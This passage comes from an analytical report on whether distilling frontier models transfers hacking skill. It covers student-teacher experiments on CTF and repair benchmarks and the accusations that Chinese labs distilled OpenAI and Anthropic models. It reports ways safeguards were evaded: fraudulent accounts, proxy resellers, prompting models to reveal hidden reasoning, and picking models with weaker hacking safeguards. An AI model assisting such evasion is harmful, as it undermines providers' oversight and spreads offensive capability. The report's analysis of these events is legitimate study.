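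| CTF-Dojo, 32B (August 2025) | Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3 | 486 | three CTF sets, 323 tasks | 22.0 | 31.9 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 37.2 |
| Cyber-Zero, 32B (August 2025) | DeepSeek-V3 | 9,464 | three CTF sets, 323 tasks | 22.0 | 33.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 37.2 |

The share of the gap closed depends heavily on the closed model chosen for comparison. The Cyber-Zero student closed 75% of its gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the team's two papers give different averages, 39.0% and 43.3%, which put the share at 67% and 54% respectively. Only the lower average fits the separate benchmark scores in the CTF-Dojo paper.

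### How much of the gain came from the teacher

A student model can improve through distillation without a stronger teacher. Lbath and colleagues tested this by training Gemma 4 31B on 880 of its own successful traces. It then repaired 97 of the 150 vulnerabilities, up from 87. Training on GPT-5.4-mini's traces had added 22 repairs, so Gemma could have gained about 10 of those without any closed model. The other 12 are half of the original gap of 24. Some of those 12 may also be due to the number of traces, since GPT-5.4-mini supplied a third more.

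For smaller students, the closed teacher made little difference on SEC-bench. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma made 25 repairs after learning from GPT-5.4-mini and 24 after learning from the larger Gemma. The smallest student made 14 repairs with GPT-5.4-mini as its teacher and 16 with Gemma. On PatchEval, a repair benchmark with 230 vulnerabilities in other programming languages, students of GPT-5.4-mini scored higher at every size, by 2.4 to 6.7 points.

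Students in three of the experiments also outscored their teachers. OpenAegis beat GLM-5.2 by 14.8 points on CyberGym, and both of the Amazon team's students scored above DeepSeek-V3's 30.3%. One reason is that the researchers trained the students only on successful attempts, so a teacher that solves a problem once in six tries still provides a correct example and none of its failures. This resembles a single round of reinforcement learning, with the teacher making the attempts.

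The teachers also had help. DeepSeek-V3 was given hints from human write-ups, and Yang and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 a written general procedure for analysing vulnerabilities. With the procedure, GLM-5.2 solved 46.5% of tasks in 15-minute attempts, compared with 43.3% in an hour without it. OpenAegis was not given the procedure, but after training it worked in much the same way. Some of what these students learned therefore came from people, through the teachers' traces.

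These results suggest that a closed teacher is useful but replaceable. Amazon's CTF-Dojo avoided models from OpenAI and Anthropic because those companies restrict distillation, and it still closed about 65% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These experiments can't rule out that an open-weight teacher had itself learned from a closed model earlier in a cascade.

The traces of Lbath and colleagues also show what the students learned. Before training, the 12B Gemma typically edited the code repeatedly without testing its changes, and it tested a repair in only 20.7% of tasks. After training, it did so in 82.7%, but its success rate among the tasks where it tested was about the same as before, so it had mainly learned to check its work. The 31B model already tested its repairs in 92.7% of tasks before training, and its gain came mostly from writing better repairs. Testing helps with almost any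 programming job, which is one reason to think that general coding data could raise security scores too.

### Does general coding skill carry over?

Coding skill might carry over to security tasks because the two kinds of work are similar. To find a flaw, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, follow data through it, write a small program, run it, and revise the program when the output is unexpected. Coding agents already do this routinely. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a study of automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), describes the ordinary abilities of coding agents as overlapping strongly with the practical mechanics of web exploitation.

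The most prominent example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe it as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks and that its skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. If so, better general training was enough to produce a large gain in security skill. But Mythos Preview was not trained to copy another model. A developer that distils a frontier model's coding answers gets only part of what that training produced, and the security skill may depend on the rest.

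Results from open-weight models also provide some evidence that coding skill carries over to security tasks. In Yang and colleagues' CyberGym test, Kimi K2.7, which they classify as a general-purpose model, solved 51.7% of tasks without their security training, only 6.4 points below OpenAegis. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, whose reinforcement learning concentrated on maths, code and science, scored over 90% on a multiple-choice test of offensive security knowledge from the research organisation MITRE. However, answering questions about attacks is much easier than carrying one out, and R1 could have learned the facts from web pages during its initial training.

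The clearest evidence that coding skill does not carry over to security tasks comes from two SWE-agent-LM models, which specialise in repairing software. SWE-smith, the project behind them, makes training data for software repair by planting bugs in working programs. Zhuo and colleagues ran both models on the three CTF benchmarks alongside ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes.

| Model | Before security training | After 9,464 Cyber-Zero traces |
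|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.8 | 16.8 |
| SWE-agent-LM 7B | 0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 23.2 | 27.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM 32B | 12.7 | 26.3 |

Training in software repair cut the 32B model's score on the security challenges to almost half that of the ordinary model, and the 7B model with the same training solved none. The repair training also gave neither model an advantage once it had been trained on security traces as well. (The two Amazon papers print the same scores for the ordinary models but call them Qwen2.5-Instruct in one and Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct in the other. SWE-agent-LM comes from the Coder version.) Zhuo and colleagues conclude that skill at debugging and completing code does not transfer to security, which needs deeper exploration and specialised tools.

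That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. When the researchers read the 7B model's attempts, they found that it often failed to follow basic instructions, and they suspected severe overfitting to software tasks. Such a model would do badly at almost any new task, whatever it knew about code. The experiment does show that training a small model on one narrow kind of programming task can damage it, but a large developer would normally mix distilled coding answers with many other kinds of data.

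A failing test usually reveals an ordinary bug, however, while a vulnerability sits in software that passes its tests and works normally, and only a hostile input exposes it. Repairing failing programs therefore gives little practice at looking for problems that nothing has pointed out.

There is better evidence for carry-over in the opposite direction, from security tasks to general command-line work. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used cooperating Claude agents to turn public vulnerability notices into more than 1,000 repair tasks that a program can check. Training Qwen3-32B on traces from such tasks raised its score on LiveCVEBench, the paper's own set of 190 recent vulnerabilities, from 5.3% to 35.8%, which the abstract places above Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its score on Terminal-Bench, which tests general command-line work, rose from 12.5% to 31.3%. The two kinds of task therefore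 have something in common, though some of it may be only the format, since the security tasks were packaged in the same way as Terminal-Bench's. CVE-Factory also shows how a closed model can help train another model without being imitated, since Claude built the tasks regardless of which model wrote the traces.

### Anthropic's finding

Anthropic stated in September 2026 that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber security even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning ability drives performance on nearly every task, so a student model that acquires the reasoning also improves in areas that nobody targeted.

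If this is right, a provider can't stop others from copying its model's hacking skill just by refusing security questions, because ordinary programming answers would teach much of it. But Anthropic published no data or methods with the statement, and did not name the student model or the test, or give the number of exchanges or the size of the effect. "Little" security content could mean none or a few per cent, and a few per cent of a large collection could be enough to produce the effect. The CTF-Dojo student gained almost ten points from 486 security traces, and Anthropic counts some of the disputed campaigns in millions of exchanges.

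The statement also leaves out what Anthropic compared the student with. If the comparison was with the student before training, the student might have improved just as much by training on its own successful traces, as Gemma partly did. Few outsiders could run the same experiment without breaking the terms of use.

The nearest public parallel is in chemistry. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that open-weight models became more capable of harmful chemistry after training on a frontier model's seemingly harmless answers. Those answers were also about chemistry, so the training data was closer to the dangerous task than everyday programming is to a cyberattack.

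A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could train three copies of one base model on the same number of traces, one on a stronger model's ordinary coding work, one on the base model's own coding work, and one on the stronger model's security work, then run all three on the same security tasks. Any lead of the first copy over the second would show how much security skill comes with distilled coding answers. Any lead of the third over the first would show how much more a developer gains by collecting security answers. CyberForge made the comparison with self-teaching, and Cyber-Zero tested models trained on general software, but neither experiment combined the two.

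Until someone does, the partial evidence favours some carry-over. Mythos Preview is hard to explain otherwise, and so is Kimi K2.7's score unless its developer trained it on security tasks without saying so. The SWE-smith result suggests that the effect depends on a broad mix of data and probably on a large student. The size of the effect is much less certain, as is how much of it a student can get from a teacher's text alone.

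### From benchmark scores to attacks

The scores cover only parts of what an attacker does. SEC-bench and LiveCVEBench measure repair, which is defensive work. CyberGym gives the model a description of the flaw, so it doesn't test discovery, and it ends with a crash, which falls short of control of a machine. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* treats discovering vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate abilities, and a student model could gain much more of one than the other.

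Security training also produced uneven gains in *CT0*. The small model became much better at CTF subtasks and at reviewing Java code for flaws, where its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 88.8%. But when it answered without the separate classifier that Mayoral-Vilches added, its accuracy at recognising phishing emails fell from 72.0% to 60.1%. It also became less accurate at extracting facts from vulnerability reports. The smallest CyberForge student shows a similar loss within a single benchmark. It made nine repairs before learning from GPT-5.4-mini and 14 afterwards, but none of the original nine were among the 14.

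CTF challenges are also neater than real software. Their designers plant a flaw that a competitor can find in a limited time, and the solver knows it is there. Lbath and colleagues argue that training on such idealised tasks transfers poorly to real projects. The challenges also vary widely in difficulty. Of the 37 additional challenges that the Cyber-Zero student solved, 15 came from a set for high-school students and 17 from a university competition. On Cybench, which uses challenges from professional competitions, the number it solved rose from two to seven out of 40. A few lucky attempts could change that result considerably.

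A model can also score high on one benchmark and low on another. GPT-5.4-mini repaired 74.0% of the vulnerabilities in SEC-bench but only 13.0% of those in PatchEval under its strict standard. *SecProbe* (2026) generates new repair tasks and adapts their selection to the model being tested, and the best of nine frontier models scored 28.33% on it. If a student model matches its teacher on one set of tasks, those tasks may be unable to distinguish between the two.

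Long attacks are the largest gap in the evidence. The Amazon team stopped each attempt after 40 turns, and Mayoral-Vilches stopped after five. OpenAegis solved 48.7% of the CyberGym tasks that needed more than 40 tool calls, nearly ten points below its overall score. That figure fell to 40.2% when the software around the model kept the full history of earlier work instead of condensing it as the model's memory filled up. An attack on a company network can take far more steps, but none of the experiments in the first table used a cyber range, a simulated network built to test attacks of that length.

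None of them combined distillation with reinforcement learning on security tasks either. Zhuo and colleagues call this a natural next step for CTF-Dojo, whose challenges already include the automatic checks that reinforcement learning needs. A student trained on a teacher's traces would solve enough of the challenges to learn from its own attempts, as R1's students did in maths and code. The published gains may therefore understate what a well-funded developer could achieve by using both methods.

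## The dispute over whether DeepSeek and others trained on OpenAI's models

The researchers in the experiments described so far named their teacher models. Companies that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic have an obvious reason not to, so whether they trained on a closed model's outputs, as the first of the four conditions requires, is a matter of accusation and denial. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of this since January 2025, and Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, since September 2026.

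### The first accusations

Within ten days of R1's release on 20 January 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft were investigating a group linked to DeepSeek. According to the passage 404 Media quoted, they were examining whether the group had obtained output from OpenAI's technology without authorisation. The group could have broken OpenAI's terms of service by doing so, or removed limits on how much data it could take. Bloomberg also reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed large transfers through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024, which would have been early enough to help R1.

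David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed on Fox News on 28 January that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but he gave no details (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI was more cautious that week, citing only indications that DeepSeek "may have" distilled its models. O'Brien and Chan (2025), in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?*, found that neither Sacks nor OpenAI had disclosed specific evidence. 404 Media complained that OpenAI had itself trained on other people's writing without asking them. That may affect how much sympathy OpenAI deserves, but it isn't evidence about whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models.

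In its April 2025 report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The committee relied on a statement from OpenAI, which said that DeepSeek employees had got round safeguards to extract reasoning from its models, and had used the models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. These claims were much more specific than anything Sacks had offered, but they came from OpenAI, so the committee's finding isn't independent confirmation.

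### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek responded in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the paper's supplement, they wrote that the base model's training data was plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But they had noticed that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model might have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. They denied intentionally adding text generated by OpenAI's models during the "cooldown", the last phase of pre-training.

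DeepSeek directly answered the charge of copied reasoning, but its statements don't address whether its staff used OpenAI's models to grade answers or filter data. Outsiders can't check because DeepSeek has not published the training data. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that rates developers on disclosure, gives DeepSeek no point for explaining how it acquired its data, partly because DeepSeek has not accounted for all the data it used between V3 and R1. That gap includes the set of about 200,000 non-reasoning examples used to train R1, because DeepSeek took some of them from V3's earlier fine-tuning data.

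DeepSeek's best defence is R1-Zero, whose maths score rose by 62 points during reinforcement learning with no worked examples. OpenAI was also hiding the raw reasoning of its o1 model at the time, so a customer could not simply have bought it. If DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero is accurate, the company had a way to teach reasoning without OpenAI.

R1-Zero still depended on a strong base model. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explained that reinforcement learning can move the right answer to first place if it is already among a model's top 15 or so guesses. Some of the base model's skill at guessing may have come from other models' outputs on the web. OpenAI's models could therefore have helped R1 even if nobody at DeepSeek sent them a request, but nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much.

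### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the same House committee a memo about what it called DeepSeek's continuing efforts to "free-ride" on American models. According to the Reuters account in The News, OpenAI had observed the activity in accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. OpenAI also said, as quoted by Just Security, that the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation automatically and had worked on ways round its access restrictions, including outside routing services that hid where requests came from. According to a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek used unauthorised resellers. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reported that DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

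This was OpenAI's most detailed charge against DeepSeek, and software written to collect outputs for training is hard to explain as ordinary office use. But OpenAI was mostly describing conduct after R1's release. According to the Taipei Times (2026) summary of the memo, DeepSeek was gathering material for R1's successor. Evidence of collection in late 2025 makes earlier collection more plausible, but it can't show what R1, released in January 2025, was trained on.

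Mahmood, a witness before the House committee in April 2026, stated as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack, and added that a DeepSeek paper described using external data to improve R1. The R1 paper does acknowledge AI-written text on the web, but it names DeepSeek's own models as the source of R1's reasoning examples, so it does not confirm Mahmood's claim. Helen Toner, who directs a Georgetown University research centre and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, was more careful six days later. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that public information did not show how much it helped them. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

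### The Moonshot accusation

OpenAI's next accusation concerned a different company. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, described an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators had manipulated the models into reproducing that reasoning in a form the user could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. OpenAI called the activity "consistent with" adversarial distillation, its term for unauthorised distillation.

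Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, few enough for each account to look harmless. By 28 July there were 15,000 suspicious users, and OpenAI shut the operation down. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot and was unsure whether the rest was connected. OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and, citing security, declined to give Johnson any.

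If each of the 16,000 prompts produced a full reasoning trace, they would make a training set 16 times the size of s1's. That could help a good deal with maths but much less with programming, which needs far more examples. However, the count covers only two days and leaves out most of July, and some of the suspicious prompts may not have extracted a trace.

On 26 November 2026, Reuters cited a person familiar with Moonshot who said that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Reuters reported that Moonshot had switched to Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. An anonymous source is weak evidence by itself, but this one apparently didn't work for an American competitor. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters.

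### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published their own accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and allege that since late 2024 these companies have taken billions of tokens, in millions of exchanges, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

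The agencies add that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that this claim is hedged and does not allege that the government directed the activity. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations, and none of the six companies replied to requests for comment.

The agencies list the American models that each company allegedly distilled. They write that DeepSeek used 12 models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, which is impossible as written given the release dates.

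| Model on the list | Public release | First R1 or V3 version released afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
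| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 16 days later |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 14 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

(The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names that OpenAI has used. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. DeepSeek also released an experimental V3.2 on the same day as Claude Sonnet 4.5.)

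DeepSeek released the original R1 on 20 January 2025, when at least nine of the 12 models were not yet public and GPT-5 was more than six months away. Its only update to R1 that year, on 28 May, could have drawn on Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews. Claude Sonnet 4 came out six days before the update, which was hardly enough time to collect data from it and train on that data. Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after the update, so no version of R1 could have drawn on them.

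V3 had a longer series of updates. V3.1 followed GPT-5 by only two weeks, but V3.2 came nearly four months after GPT-5 and two months after Claude Sonnet 4.5. The whole list is therefore possible if "V3" includes V3.2 and the collection continued until late 2025. But the agencies say the collection ended in mid-2025, so either that date is wrong or some of the models don't belong on the list.

A similar problem affects the claim about MiniMax, a Shanghai company. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. A later update, M2.1, could explain the entry. Moonshot's list also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, so a developer can train on its outputs without an OpenAI account and without circumventing any restriction.

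None of this shows that DeepSeek didn't distil. One explanation is that the agencies recorded which American models each company was using and then added the names of that company's best-known products. If so, the lists may be good evidence that a company used American models but poor evidence that a particular product was trained on their outputs. Chinese developers also have ordinary reasons to send requests to American models, such as comparing them with their own.

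The dates also weaken the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained by distillation. The figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, published in December 2024, so it could omit only the cost of data collected before then. The agencies do not estimate that cost. DeepSeek's report already states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it is not the full cost of developing the model.

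The agencies base their claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone can't establish this. R1's student models learned a great deal from about 4.3 billion tokens, so billions of tokens from a frontier model could have a large effect on the last stages of training. But V3's base model was trained on about 3,400 times as many tokens as those students, and that work required DeepSeek's own computing power and engineers. Toner similarly argues that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but can't copy a whole model.

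For the cyber lag, it also matters what the companies were collecting. The skills on DeepSeek's list include legal work, creative writing, answering questions and acting as a coach. Finding or exploiting software flaws isn't among them, and "agentic functions" comes closest. Moonshot's list includes software engineering, mathematics and reinforcement learning, which are nearer to the skills that might carry over to hacking. (The agencies also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.)

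### What each kind of evidence can prove

Account records are the strongest evidence the American companies have. A provider can see who registered an account, how they paid, what they asked and how often. Anthropic, for example, attributes one campaign to Moonshot because details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. These records can show what kind of output a company's employees collected and how much, but the provider can't see what happened to the text afterwards. OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek staff wrote software to collect outputs for distillation comes close to proving intent, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI's reading of records it hasn't released.

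Network data, such as internet addresses, timing and the route a request takes, is more useful for linking accounts to each other than for identifying the people behind them. If thousands of new accounts send nearly identical prompts through the same few servers, they probably belong to one operation. But a proxy reseller, which resells access to a closed model and hides the real user, may mix traffic from many unrelated customers. This could be one reason OpenAI attributed only a core cluster to Moonshot. Using a reseller doesn't prove distillation, because OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China and programmers there need a workaround even for ordinary work.

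Outsiders can't inspect account records, but they can check whether two models write alike. FDD mentions that after the May 2025 update to R1, some developers claimed DeepSeek had trained it on Gemini. More recently, researchers found similarities between open-weight models and the reasoning of closed ones, though one of them told The Stack that the finding needed many caveats because there was "no proof". A close match, especially in reasoning that the provider normally hides, can suggest that one model influenced another, but the influence could have come through web pages, a purchased dataset or an open-weight model further up a distillation cascade. The models may also be similar because their developers trained on the same human-written text.

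A model calling itself ChatGPT is even weaker evidence of distillation, because it may have learned to do so from ordinary web pages. By December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 was released, the web was full of conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT. Users noticed within days that DeepSeek-V3 did the same, and many took this as a sign of copying. A year earlier, Google's Gemini had told some people writing in Chinese that it was Baidu's chatbot, which is little reason to think that Google had distilled a Chinese model. It is equally uninformative if a model doesn't call itself ChatGPT, since a developer that distilled ChatGPT could delete its name from the data.

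The evidence behind official statements usually stays secret, which makes them hard to assess. The NSA and FBI may well have intelligence that no company could gather, which would make their advisory much stronger evidence than Sacks's remark on television. But the advisory may also rely on what the companies told the agencies. According to Caixin Global, OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed hard for the investigation. If the agencies mostly repeated the companies' findings, then the memo, the advisory and the later testimony all rest on the same evidence. The errors in the dates suggest that nobody carefully checked the lists against the models they were supposed to explain.

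Accusations nearly always lack proof that the developer trained on the answers it collected. To prove that, an investigator would need the developer's training data, internal documents or a witness. A provider could also plant distinctive patterns in the answers it gives to suspicious accounts and look for them later in a rival's model. No accuser has published evidence like this for R1.

### Accident, breach of contract and covert collection

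The word "distillation" in this dispute covers three kinds of conduct, which deserve different judgements.

Accidental contamination happens when a developer collects web pages that contain other models' answers. DeepSeek admits to this, and any developer that trains on recent web pages faces the same problem. The developer has no contract with OpenAI and sends it no requests, but the answers could still affect its model, as Kambhampati's point about good guessers implies.

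A customer may also pay for access openly and then train a competing model on the answers. That breaks the provider's terms, and Toner describes the Chinese companies' alleged conduct as a contractual violation. It is less clear whether this is also theft. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied the government instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. American companies also disagree with one another. In July 2026 Microsoft, which had helped start the DeepSeek investigation 18 months earlier, signed a letter with Nvidia and Meta urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary methods of model development with unauthorised data collection.

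Covert collection adds deception, such as false accounts, hidden routes or tricks that make a model reveal reasoning its provider withholds. OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of this in the February 2026 memo, and Moonshot in the account of July's campaign. Anthropic makes a similar accusation against Moonshot, and the anonymous source quoted by Reuters treats distillation as part of the company's normal work. Together, these three accounts make the case against Moonshot considerably stronger than the case that DeepSeek built R1 this way. The public evidence about R1 is still mostly OpenAI's allegation and DeepSeek's denial.

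OpenAI now presents covert collection as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, has a section on why protecting exact reasoning traces matters for cyber security.

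## Anthropic's reports of distillation from Claude

Anthropic has published many more figures on suspected distillation than OpenAI has. In three disclosures during 2026, it accused seven Chinese companies of collecting Claude's outputs, and for six of them it counted the exchanges (one request and its reply). In the last disclosure, Anthropic also alleged that Z.ai targeted American models' hacking skill shortly before releasing GLM-5.3, which is the allegation most directly relevant to the cyber lag.

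### The three disclosures

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through proxy resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the suspected distillation with other customers' requests. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that in some cases other providers had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers.

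The second disclosure was a letter to two senators dated 10 June. Reuters reported its contents two weeks later in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen.

The third report, on 10 September, was part of a long document on the misuse of Claude. Anthropic described campaigns by seven companies since February, all against models on general sale rather than the restricted Mythos models. There is no count for the seventh company, SenseTime, because it allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

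| Disclosure | Company | Exchanges (at least) | Period counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | not stated |
| February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | not stated |
| February | MiniMax | 13 million | not stated |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
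| September | Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The two Alibaba figures overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so adding them would double-count those five weeks. The letter's total averages 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, the nine days in April that only the letter covers would raise Alibaba's total from 151 million to about 157 million. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. That is consistent with the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. It would mean the campaign grew several-fold after Anthropic wrote to the senators, though Anthropic may instead have found more of the accounts later.

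The February counts can't overlap with the later ones, because the later periods all began after Anthropic published the February counts. DeepSeek's count was about 80 times higher in two weeks of July than in the entire February disclosure.

Anthropic says the transcripts helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but Alibaba released the first Qwen 3.5 model in February, two months before the earliest traffic in either count. Anthropic may have seen earlier traffic that it left out of the totals, or it may mean a later version of Qwen 3.5.

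### Answers, grades and tasks

The campaigns mostly targeted general skills such as coding, reasoning and tool use. In February, Anthropic also listed computer vision among Moonshot's targets. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions as well, probably to teach its own models to steer away from sensitive topics. Alibaba's targets, listed in September, included software engineering, long tasks and "kernel development", which probably means writing low-level code for AI chips. Only Z.ai's campaign had a part specifically about hacking.

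The companies used Claude to train their own models in three ways, the most familiar of which was collecting worked answers. Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, then saved the text for supervised fine-tuning. Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to recover reasoning that Anthropic normally hides or summarises. Xiaomi took conversations between its own models and their users, ran them through Claude, and saved Claude's versions.

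Claude also graded answers for reinforcement learning, and its scores replaced the rewards a program would have given. Grading takes many exchanges. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step, so having a teacher grade them all would have taken 512 exchanges per step, or about 5.3 million over the full run of 10,400 steps. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have covered only about 293 steps, even if all were used for grading.

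The third use was to create tasks. Anthropic says some companies wanted tens of thousands of unique problems for reinforcement learning. Z.ai had Claude write tasks with solutions and tests, and Xiaomi had it rebuild programmers' working environments from old transcripts. A good task can be far more useful than a single answer, since the student model can attempt it repeatedly and a program can check every attempt.

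Some of the alleged use was ordinary engineering help. SenseTime used Claude to write the software for its distillation project and to monitor training runs, and Alibaba used it for research on model design. Such help may speed up a developer's work without transferring any of Claude's skill to the student model.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training, so its customers supplied realistic questions that it would otherwise have had to invent. The forwarded requests sent confidential data from both companies' customers to Anthropic, including, in DeepSeek's case, live passwords for a Russian government database.

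If this is true, it also complicates measuring the cyber lag. A tester who uses Kimi through Moonshot's service might receive some of Claude's answers and credit them to Kimi. Testing the downloaded weights avoids this problem.

### Z.ai's attempt to collect hacking skill

Anthropic calls Z.ai by its Chinese name, Zhipu, and describes two operations. In the first, a general one, Z.ai used 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days in June to record the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, then sent the traces back through Claude to clean them up for training its GLM models. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in this cleanup. It attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Z.ai over the same ten days, and 3.4 million over 17 days. Each figure appears to include the one before it, which would make the total 3.4 million.

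The second operation came shortly before the release of GLM-5.3. Z.ai's researchers turned public collections of known vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges and wanted a strong American model to solve them. They first tried Fable, the most capable Claude model on general sale, but gave up after its safeguards against hacking requests spoiled the results. They then used the top model of another American company, which Anthropic doesn't name, to produce the solutions, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says the researchers chose these two models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

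Z.ai was therefore seeking worked solutions to security challenges, along with grades to help select the good ones. This approach closely resembles the CTF-Dojo and CyberForge experiments, in which training on a teacher model's successful attempts clearly improved the student model.

The amount Z.ai obtained is unknown. Anthropic gives no separate count for the hacking part, and its total of 3.4 million covers everything Z.ai did with Claude in those 17 days. The solutions came from another company's model, so most of the valuable material would not appear in Anthropic's records as Claude's output. Anthropic also has not published the number of challenges, the share that the other model solved, or any evidence that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on the solutions.

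Even a small collection could have had an effect, since both experiments used fewer than 1,200 traces, but the students in those experiments started from much weaker models than Z.ai's. Z.ai could also have trained its model on the challenges by reinforcement learning if a program could check the solutions. A teacher would then mainly have helped with the challenges that the model never solved by itself.

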